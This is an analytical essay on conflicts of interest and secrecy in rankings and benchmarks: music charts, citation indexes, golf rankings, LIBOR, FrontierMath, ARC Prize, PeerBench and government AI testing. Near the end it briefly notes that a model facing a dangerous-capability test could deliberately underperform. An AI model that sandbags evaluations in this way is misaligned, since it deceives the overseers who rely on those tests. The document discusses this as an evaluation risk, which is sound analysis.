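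Luminate also does business with the companies whose records it counts. A profile published by A2IM, a trade body for independent labels, describes Luminate as working closely with labels and artists but operating independently of its investors. A case study on Luminate's website describes a streaming service that used Luminate's research to increase its influence with industry partners. Streaming services supply the counts for the chart, so Luminate has customers among both the contestants and the sources of its data.

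Nobody has shown that this makes the chart favour one label over another. Luminate has little reason to favour one, because all the large labels are potential customers. A more plausible risk is that it is too lenient with all of them. Billboard relied on weak evidence from Luminate when it allowed merchandise bundles again in 2023. The change benefited labels and artists, but every label could use the new rule.

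Clarivate is in a similar position. Its *Segment Information* places the Web of Science in a division that serves universities and libraries, and edgar.tools' *CLARIVATE PLC*, a summary of the company's filings, says that customers pay mainly through subscriptions and other recurring contracts. Publishers also buy its journal data. Until 2024 Clarivate owned ScholarOne, software that many journals use to receive manuscripts. When it reported its 2025 results, Clarivate said it was trying to sell its life sciences business to concentrate on academia and intellectual property. The sale would make universities more important to it.

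Some of Clarivate's decisions have gone against its customers' interests. Universities want their staff on its list of highly cited researchers, partly because the Shanghai ranking of universities counts them, and Clarivate excluded about 2,400 people from the list in 2025. It has also suppressed a Wiley journal and delisted one of Elsevier's. These decisions are some evidence against favouritism towards large customers, but leniency towards publishers in general is harder to rule out. Loose suppression thresholds, like those The Scholarly Kitchen inferred, suit publishers as a group, but a careful statistician might also choose them to avoid suppressing honest journals.

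### Golf tours on the board

The Official World Golf Ranking (OWGR) helps decide who plays in the majors, the four most important tournaments in men's golf. OWGR lists seven voting board members, four of whom represent the organizations that run the majors. The other three represent the PGA Tour, the European tour and the remaining tours whose events offer ranking points. The chairman, Trevor Immelman, has no vote.

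*Are the official world golf rankings biased?* (2013), by Mark Broadie and Richard Rendleman, found that PGA Tour players ranked 26 to 37 places lower on average than equally skilled players from other tours, based on results from 2002 to 2010. The ranking therefore put players from the richest tour at a disadvantage, although such a board might be expected to favour them. Broadie and Rendleman estimated each golfer's skill from his scores, allowing for the difficulty of the course in each round but using no information about his tour, and compared the resulting ranking with the official one. A second method, based on who beat whom in the same tournaments, gave similar results.

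This is good evidence of bias, and the bias was against a tour with a seat on the board. The gap tended to be largest for golfers ranked about 40th to 120th in skill, where it could easily decide who received an invitation. In 2022, OWGR adopted a formula based on players' scores, and Broadie now provides data analysis for the ranking on the PGA Tour's behalf.

The sharper conflict came with LIV Golf, a league that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2022 by hiring players away from the established tours, which suspended them. LIV applied for ranking points that July. The heads of the PGA Tour and the European tour recused themselves, as did the other tours' representative, so the decision fell to the four organizations behind the majors, which rejected the application in October 2023.

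AP's *LIV Golf loses its bid to earn ranking points* reports that Peter Dawson, then OWGR's chairman, thought a formula could deal with LIV's small fields and shorter tournaments. The obstacle to awarding points was that LIV had the same 48 players all season, and some had contracts that protected them however badly they played. Most tours replace 20% to 25% of their players each year. The board also worried about LIV's team contest. In one tournament Sebastian Munoz needed to hole a long putt to force a play-off for the individual title, but he played it safe because his team was leading by a stroke.

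These objections were serious, because when a league's members mostly play one another, as in Claude Bloodgood's prison chess pool, few results show how they compare with anyone else. But LIV's leading players still faced golfers from other tours at the majors, and a method like Broadie and Rendleman's could have used those results.

The exclusion clearly made the ranking less accurate. At the end of LIV's first season, 24 of its players were in the world's top 100. By October 2023 only six were, and Bryson DeChambeau, who won the US Open eight months later, was not among them. Dawson himself said LIV's players were obviously good enough for the ranking. This doesn't show that the board acted to protect the established tours, because a neutral board with the same entry rules might have rejected LIV too.

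LIV applied again in 2025, and OWGR (2026) announced a compromise on 3 February. Only the top ten finishers in each LIV event, including ties, would earn points. OWGR objected that LIV's fields averaged 57 players, below the required 75, and that LIV recruited many of its players instead of making them qualify. LIV Golf (2026) replied that the rule treated 11th place the same as 57th, and that no other tour had ever faced such a restriction. LIV was right on the first point, because finishing 11th instead of 57th is evidence of how well a golfer plays, however he got into the league. The cut-off penalizes LIV for its entry rules but makes the ranking a less accurate measure of its players. Clarivate makes a similar trade-off when it suppresses a journal's impact factor instead of correcting it.

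The compromise lasted one season. LIV filed for bankruptcy on 8 September 2026, and CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head for exits* reports that LIV announced on 5 November that it would close. According to ABC News' *LIV players offered a European tour lifeline* (2026), the European tour has agreed to give nine former LIV players a set number of invitations, while about two dozen others received no offer. The PGA Tour bans players for a year after their last LIV event. Tours represented on the ranking's board therefore still control much of these players' access to ranking points, even though the dispute over LIV's own events is over.

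### Arena's paying customers

Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, AI developers and model laboratories, according to its *FAQ*. It therefore earns money by helping some contestants improve the models it ranks.

Arena's investors, who valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, have a further conflict of interest. One of the largest, Andreessen Horowitz, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. An investor in both a custodian and its contestants could profit from a flattering score, though there is no evidence that any investor has influenced one.

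Singh and colleagues found that large developers received more battles and more data than others. Paid evaluations can't explain this, because Arena began selling them in September 2025, five months after the period the study covers. Arena may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with large developers, or it may simply have shown users the models they most wanted to try. To find out whether payment now makes a difference, an outsider would need to know which developers are customers and compare how Arena treats them with how it treats others of similar rank. Arena doesn't publish a list of its customers' purchases.

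### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI as its funder |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, and Epoch thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper |
| January 2025 | An Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors hadn't known about the funding, and Epoch disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access |

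Other leading models were scoring less than 2% when OpenAI announced o3's result (Fortune, 2025). Readers took that result as an independent measure of a breakthrough, and few knew that OpenAI had paid for the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted it should have done so consistently. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Epoch's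 Tamay Besiroglu said Epoch should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Besiroglu's first statement described this set as if it already existed, but the project's lead mathematician corrected this, saying Epoch was still developing it, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called bruce. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody could check it against problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

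OpenAI denied training on the problems, but its promise to Epoch not to do so had been only verbal. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that drew attention to the funding, argued that a written promise would be worth more because a whistleblower could then expose OpenAI to legal risk. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can learn from the problems which kinds of mathematics the test rewards, while its competitors can't.

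Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, which is a fair criticism. Their claim that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" goes too far, because a conflict of interest makes a score doubtful without making it wrong. They also concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove.

Later tests provide some evidence about bias. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The earlier, higher score may not reflect bias, because it came from a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had also updated the set of problems. A better test is to compare a model's scores on problems that OpenAI can and can't see, since memorized answers should raise only the first score. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 Pro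 did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, solving 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back and 5 of the 28 available to OpenAI.

Such comparisons can detect only large effects. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and Epoch compares its scores on 50 problems whose solutions are withheld from OpenAI and 240 others. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so an advantage of 5 or 10 points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI still receives the 50 questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

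Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. Readers can at least take the conflict into account, though OpenAI still has access to problems that its competitors can't see.

### Eight researchers' trust in leaderboards

People who use a ranking may not know or care who pays for it. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they choose AI models. They conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. One interviewee described a ranking as a way to limit the number of models to consider.

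Seven of the eight researchers relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. They said they trusted their peers most, then independent evaluators, and the companies selling the models least. All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes over fixed tests, although five mentioned that people could manipulate the votes. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs, but only one raised conflicts of interest among the organizations that run the leaderboards.

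The study can't show how common these attitudes are. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one Canadian university and the participants' own contacts, and six of the eight participants were still students. One researcher did all the interviews and analysis. The main finding is also less firm than it sounds, because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand and so can't have relied on them much. The interviewer showed them examples, so some of the distrust, and the unanimous preference for voting, may have been first impressions.

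The interviews are still a useful warning about disclosure. A conflict of interest statement helps only those who read it, and someone who picks a model on a colleague's recommendation may never visit the leaderboard that impressed the colleague.

### Competitors who check one another

MLPerf is a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its custodian is MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD. These companies compete in the tests and also help write the rules, so the conflict of interest could hardly be plainer. MLCommons deals with it by letting competitors inspect each other's work:

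1. Working groups drawn from the members choose the tests. In the closed division, every company must run the same AI model, and its results must stay close to a set level of accuracy, typically 99% of the original model's. A company therefore can't gain speed by letting the model make more mistakes.
2. Each company runs the tests on its own systems and submits its results, code and logs by a common deadline.
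3. Before MLCommons publishes anything, the companies examine one another's submissions and file objections, which a committee of the submitters decides.
4. A company whose result breaks a rule can correct it, withdraw it or move it to the open division, where the rules are looser.
5. In the tests of running models, an auditor with no ties to the company can check a submission picked at random, and the committee can choose a second one.

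Software also tests for particular tricks. For example, a system could appear fast by storing its answers and reusing them when questions repeat, so one test compares its speed on repeated questions with its speed on different ones.

The review does remove results. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi and colleagues, 2020) reports that reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results from the first round of tests for running models, in 2019. MLCommons's predecessor published only 166 results. Some systems had missed the required accuracy or response speed, and other problems came from misreading the rules. The rejections were not findings of cheating. Companies can withdraw results before publication, so the public tables for later rounds don't show how many failed.

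Competitors make good inspectors because they understand the technology and lose sales if someone else's inflated result stands. Record labels have the same motive, but they can't examine one another's sales data. Peer review is much less useful when a rule suits every member, or when companies report selectively, since each company chooses which tests to enter. It also favours companies with enough engineers to read everyone else's code. Under peer review, developers of closed AI models would have to show their competitors far more than they do now.

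### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

In the cases so far, contestants or their allies had some influence over the custodian, but nobody has shown that they used it to change a particular result. Investigators did find altered data in the World Bank's Doing Business report, a yearly ranking of 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments advertised their ranks and changed laws to improve them. The ranked governments, including China, are also the Bank's shareholders, and some paid it for advice on how to reform.

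In 2020, after staff reported irregularities, the Bank suspended the report and reviewed its data. It found that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported in September 2021 that senior managers had pressed the team to improve China's position while the Bank was asking its members for more capital. The team then looked for data it could change and altered China's scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, denied putting improper pressure on staff. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her on.

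The Bank ended the ranking on the day it published WilmerHale's findings. The replacement, Business Ready, scores economies on separate topics but does not combine the scores into an overall ranking, so governments have no single rank to lobby over.

A published formula wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the managers changed the data that went into it. The irregular data didn't always help the country. Azerbaijan ranked 34th in the 2020 edition, but the corrected figures put it at 28th.

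### LIBOR and the principles of 2013

LIBOR was an interest rate that determined payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another. The custodian was the British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body. It discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

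The banks that submitted estimates for LIBOR held contracts whose value depended on it. With 16 banks on a panel, LIBOR was the average of the middle eight estimates. A bank in that group could raise its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and, if it stayed in the group, lift LIBOR by 0.005 points. On a $10 billion contract that reset every three months, this was worth $125,000. In June 2012 Barclays admitted that its traders had asked for favourable estimates and that its staff had often obliged, and it agreed to pay about £290 million. Other banks later reached settlements.

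In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Four of them would apply to AI with little change:

| Subject | What IOSCO asks of a custodian | What it could mean for an AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Identify, manage and disclose them, and don't tie the pay of staff who determine the benchmark to its level | Name the funders, and everyone who can see the questions, before publishing the first score |
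| Changes of method | Explain a proposed change, give notice, consult users and publish their comments with replies | Announce a new scoring rule before anyone knows whom it will help |
| Complaints | Have people who weren't involved in the disputed decision investigate it, and keep the records for at least five years | Let a developer challenge a score without appealing to the person who graded it |
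| Ending a benchmark | Plan for it in writing, and help users move to an alternative | Run the old and new tests side by side on the same models for a while |

Epoch's late disclosure would have failed the first of these. The fourth would have helped users of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI directed them to a replacement, then withdrew its support for that replacement five months later. Public consultation suits AI benchmarks less well when a custodian has to close a loophole quickly, or when explaining a fault would reveal the questions.

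The principles alone didn't save LIBOR. A new administrator took over in 2014, but few banks were still borrowing from one another in the way LIBOR assumed, so the estimates were based on few actual loans. Regulators phased it out, and most dollar LIBOR rates ended in June 2023. The main replacements use records of actual transactions, much as Billboard replaced shop clerks' reports with till data.

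### A separate police force for athletics

A custodian that also promotes its sport or website has a reason to overlook cheating by the stars. World Athletics, the governing body for track and field, was an extreme case. In 2020, a French court convicted its former president, Lamine Diack, of taking part in a scheme in which Russian athletes paid to have positive doping tests covered up.

In 2017 World Athletics moved its anti-doping and anti-corruption work to a new body, the Athletics Integrity Unit. The unit has its own board and staff, decides which cases to investigate, and brings charges before a tribunal separate from the federation's management. The federation still pays for the unit, so the separation isn't complete.

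The unit has pursued athletes whom a promoter would want to protect. Its cases led to bans for Christian Coleman, then the world 100-metre champion, in 2020, and for Ruth Chepngetich, holder of the women's marathon world record, in 2025. These bans are good evidence that the unit acts independently, but much weaker evidence that doping has fallen. As with Clarivate's suppressions, a unit that looks harder will catch more people even if fewer are cheating. Without knowing how many athletes dope undetected, nobody can say how much the unit deters doping.

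## Who holds the questions and runs the test

A custodian that is independent of its contestants still has to decide who may see the questions. If it publishes them, anyone can check the test or train a model on it. If it hides them, outsiders have to trust that the questions are fair and the answers right. Epoch hid nearly all of FrontierMath, and later had to correct or remove 42% of it.

### Open tests and hidden tests

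*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a Stanford-led analysis by Truong, Wang and colleagues, divides a benchmark into two parts. Its content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for turning answers into a score. Its design is the explanation of what it measures and the evidence that it does. A custodian can publish one and hide the other. The SAT, an American college admission test, works roughly this way. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

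HELM, the Stanford project, is open in both respects. It has 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measure, and it publishes the prompts, the models' answers and the scoring software. Anyone who doubts a score can go through the answers one by one. Developers can also train on nearly all of it. (HELM's medical version withholds some questions to protect patients' privacy.)

Scale AI, the company that wrote GSM1k, keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards private. Experts write the questions, and Scale runs the models, excluding any that may already have been exposed to the prompts. Outsiders can't repeat the test or look for faulty questions. Truong and colleagues class SEAL as closed in design too, though they credit Scale with publishing its methods.

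Truong and colleagues also see a problem in Scale's main business, selling training data to AI developers. Scale's customers could gain an advantage even if no questions leak, because training examples and test questions from the same company may resemble each other. The risk is plausible, but Truong and colleagues do not estimate its size.

A custodian can also bias a test through its choice of questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organizers kept only those that a few chosen models had failed. Suppose two models each solve half of the candidate questions, independently of each other. If the custodian keeps only questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second about 50%, although they are equally good. Readers can account for this bias if they know how the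 custodian chose the questions, which is a good reason to publish the test's design even when the questions are secret.

Truong and colleagues recommend that combination of hidden content and open design. Their case for hiding the scoring formula, which they count as content, is weaker. They cite a 2018 economic model by Florian Ederer and colleagues, in which a custodian announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. Suppose the weights for mathematics and coding will be either 80% and 20% or the reverse, and a developer can add ten points in one subject or five in each. Putting all its effort into mathematics raises its overall score by either 8 points or 2, depending on the weights. Splitting the effort raises it by 5 either way. Both strategies gain 5 points on average, so a cautious developer will choose the certain gain and improve in both subjects.

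Keeping the weights secret could discourage developers from concentrating on whatever counts most. But outsiders also use published formulas to check the custodian, as Szczecinski and Roatis did with FIFA's. If the weights were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the custodian had chosen them at random or to favour a contestant.

### Questions sent to a developer's server

People who sit an exam forget most of the questions, but the developer of a closed AI model can keep a copy of the whole test after one run. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the custodian has to send the full text of every question there. The developer wouldn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to work out the answers.

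Custodians have tried several compromises:

| Test | Who can see the questions | Who runs the model | How often a developer can enter | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | The custodian, and developers whose servers receive them | The custodian | The custodian decides case by case | Questions that a developer keeps |
| ARC Prize, private set | A few trusted parties | Kaggle, with no internet connection | Repeatedly during a contest | A little information through any scores shown |
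| Traditional Kaggle contest | Contestants, without the answers | Contestants | Repeatedly, up to a limit | Answers, through public scores or by solving the questions by hand |
| LiveBench, renewed monthly | Everyone, after the evaluation | Its research team, and anyone who wants to rerun published questions | Without limit on published questions | Any questions that stay in use after publication |

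### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that tests whether AI models can work out unfamiliar rules. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model studies a few pairs of coloured grids and then has to complete a new pair. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games. The foundation lists 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public test tasks and 120 semi-private ones for ARC-AGI-2. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones for ARC-AGI-3. Each benchmark also has a private set.

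The foundation uses the semi-private set to test the leading commercial models. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out how:

1. The developer agrees not to retain any of the data.
2. The foundation runs the model itself, once at each setting it tests, and spends at most $10,000 on a run. It turns off web search, because a search query could put a task on the web.
3. It publishes the score within 30 days of finishing, or within 30 days of the model's release if the model wasn't yet public.
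4. If it finds that somebody targeted the hidden tasks, it can remove the result, say publicly that it has done so and ban the offender permanently.

The foundation can't inspect a developer's servers, so it acknowledges that tasks may leak. Its main remedy is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. If models do better on the public tasks because developers have trained on them, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too, or that models can now solve nearly everything in both sets. On ARC-AGI-3, a leak of the semi-private games would widen the gap, because the public games are harder and models should already score higher on the semi-private ones.

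ARC Prize Foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives an early example from ARC-AGI-1. The winning program from a 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones, while a system by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. The 2020 program looks overfitted, but the semi-private tasks were also harder. GPT-4o lost 44% of its score, falling from 9% to 5%, while the 2020 program lost 56%.

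When the foundation selects an outside developer's entry for checking, it now accepts the score only if the two results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is very strict. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, and each set is a random sample of 120, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so an honest entry would fail nearly two times in three. The foundation has matched the sets for difficulty, which reduces the noise, but probably not by enough for honest entries to pass reliably.

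Smaller developers have a harder time qualifying. A commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers needs a model that does more than pass one test. Others can post results on a community leaderboard, which the foundation mostly doesn't verify.

AI developers help pay for all this. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* names five AI companies as the first outside laboratories to donate, and says the donations don't affect testing. The foundation publishes its donors' names, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about it. A panel of academics reviews the method but not each result. The foundation has no deadline for publishing the results of a model that is never released, so a developer could have several versions tested and release only the best, a gap similar to Arena's.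 The foundation says it won't serve as a development tool, but it doesn't limit the number of tests.

### Running the contestant's code

For the private set, contestants instead submit their programs to Kaggle, which runs them on the questions without an internet connection so that they can't send the tasks to anyone. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private tasks determine the intermediate scores during a contest, and the private set determines the final ranking. Kaggle contests usually have this division between a public score and a hidden final one.

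In a traditional Kaggle contest, the contestants have all the questions and submit only their answers, so they could solve some questions by hand. Running the code offline prevents this.

The best commercial models can't take part, though, because their developers would have to hand them over. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten each. The winner scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task. Claude Opus 4.5, tested through its developer's servers, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the most secure test clearly left out some of the strongest contestants.

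In face recognition, companies do hand over their software. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST, the US standards institute, invites any company to submit an algorithm and tests them all on the same images. It often keeps those images secret even after the test. A face-recognition program is much smaller than a leading language model, and its maker has less to lose if somebody copies it. For language models, the company and the tester might accept running the test on a locked-down computer that neither fully controls, but someone would have to build it and both would have to trust it.

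### Tests renewed on a schedule

A custodian that can't keep questions secret for long can replace them. LiveBench adds new ones every month and publishes them after use. Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions and replaces 100 each month, and memorizing all 600 would raise a model's score by 12 points. Three months after the developer collects its training data, half the questions are new and the advantage falls to 6 points, and after six months it's gone. The protection is weakest for models tested soon after their training data were collected.

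Renewal also needs a steady supply of good questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench depends on one team's willingness to keep writing them. Each replacement also makes new scores slightly less comparable with old ones.

The fairness of a score also depends on when the questions are written and used. Somebody who writes them after a model comes out can pick ones that the model tends to get right or wrong. If the custodian writes them first but tests models at different times, the first test may leak them to a developer's next model. Wohnig and colleagues conclude that the fairest score requires writing secret questions before the models are released, testing all the models on the same date, and never using the questions again. The questions then could not help a later model, but models tested on different dates would be hard to compare, and a developer might have to wait months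 for a result.

### Examinations for AI models

Wohnig and colleagues want AI models to sit something like a supervised school examination. Every model would answer secret questions in the same sealed environment, and the custodian would replace some of the questions at each round. Old questions would become practice material. The researchers have built a prototype, PeerBench, in which volunteers write the tests:

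1. A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, and lodges a cryptographic fingerprint of both. Changing even one character would change the fingerprint, so the contributor can't quietly alter the test later.
2. Every registered model takes the test once.
3. At least three reviewers see parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. When newer tests replace it, PeerBench publishes the test, the models' answers and the reviews, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

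Other custodians could easily adopt fingerprints as a safeguard. For example, a custodian with secret weights could publish a fingerprint of them in advance and reveal the weights afterwards. The fingerprint would show that nobody changed the file, but not whether the contributor shared it with a friend at an AI company.

PeerBench weights a test by

*w* = max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

where *q* is the reviewers' average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation, which grows with each well-rated test. A newcomer with no reputation whose test earns a rating of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.56. A veteran with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6 for a test that reviewers rated 0. Even a rating of −0.5 would leave the veteran with a weight of 0.25. Wohnig and colleagues call the formula provisional, and it gives established contributors a lot of influence over the ranking.

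Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus, and they can see the ratings others have already given, so copying those ratings is a good strategy. A reviewer who alone notices a serious fault may lose reputation by reporting it. In the full scheme, participants would also put down a deposit, which they could forfeit for systematically disagreeing with the consensus.

The prototype also lacks the sealed environment. PeerBench sends questions to the developers' own servers, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private set, so a developer could train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a new model's score as preliminary until the tests that could have leaked are out of the pool.

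Examinations need good secret questions and secure computers, which are expensive. The proposal is to cover the cost with modest entry fees and public funding. Slower results could also discourage experiments, so developers would keep using open tests for everyday work and take the examination only for a certificate. This division is sensible, but a company preparing a launch would probably advertise its open-test score without waiting for the certificate.

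Concentration of power is a harder problem. A single examining body would decide what counts as progress for every developer, and an error in its questions would affect them all. Wohnig and colleagues propose a board with rotating members from several institutions, and suggest that NIST or MLCommons, the consortium whose members review one another's MLPerf results, could host the tests. Several competing examiners would limit the damage from one bad test, but would also let developers choose which result to advertise.

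### Audit trails

Ganhotra asks less of custodians. They could keep their present tests but would publish no leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include what reviewers found wrong with the questions, any unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, the remaining uncertainty and the second score on cleaner questions mentioned earlier. In his view, neither of OpenAI's withdrawals from a coding benchmark meets this standard, because OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task.

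He would apply the same rule to developers' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the test's contents or how it had checked them. Because OpenAI wrote the questions, ran the models and chose what to publish, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4.6-point gain means anything.

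Published descriptions of benchmarks often lack basic details. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they identified the benchmark, harness and model settings, and reported costs and types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older fixed tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in one pass, so small differences mean little, but missing costs are easy to verify.

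An audit trail takes less work than an examination, but still a lot, as SWE-bench Verified showed with its thousands of reviews. It can also help people game the test. A developer could use a list of tasks with lax tests to find where an incomplete repair will pass, so the custodian should remove those tasks from the ranking before publishing the list. For a hidden test, the custodian could publish the totals and let an outside auditor see the details. The custodian may still conduct the audit itself, and a careless custodian could complete the record without finding the faults.

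### Tests run by governments

Some governments now test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, sets its own tasks and runs the models itself. Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch do similar work, but they can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

The American institute whose staff published the 2025 audit of cheating is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its officials have begun reporting informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would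 move there.

Critics worry that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. There's no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders could hardly tell while the center publishes nothing. A public body doesn't need to sell anything to the companies it tests, but the government that funds it can still pressure it.

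The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told security agencies to develop a separate, classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

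The government has a good reason to classify the questions, since an effective test of hacking could also teach people to hack. But it has also kept the procedure secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House still hadn't published the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

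The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers. The centers already have secure premises, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. An extra assessor would take time and money, but it could check the test without making the questions public.

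A developer might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high score on hacking, for example, could bring a request for early government access. Hiding the questions doesn't stop a model from doing badly on purpose, because it can give wrong answers to questions it hasn't seen before. The testers would have to look for signs that it was holding back.

### What the law requires

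Most of the rules that governments adopted in 2025 and 2026 concern safety, not the benchmark scores that companies advertise. The American order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a further agreement with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the audits include external ones and that the White House is considering making the agreement binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". ABC News reports that the administration hasn't yet said how it will check whether the companies comply.

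The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, though a draft federal law would temporarily override some state rules. California's September 2025 law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks, but doesn't require them to use any.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the developers run the evaluations themselves. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, also asks them to use independent outside evaluators, whom they choose. The code makes an exception if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.
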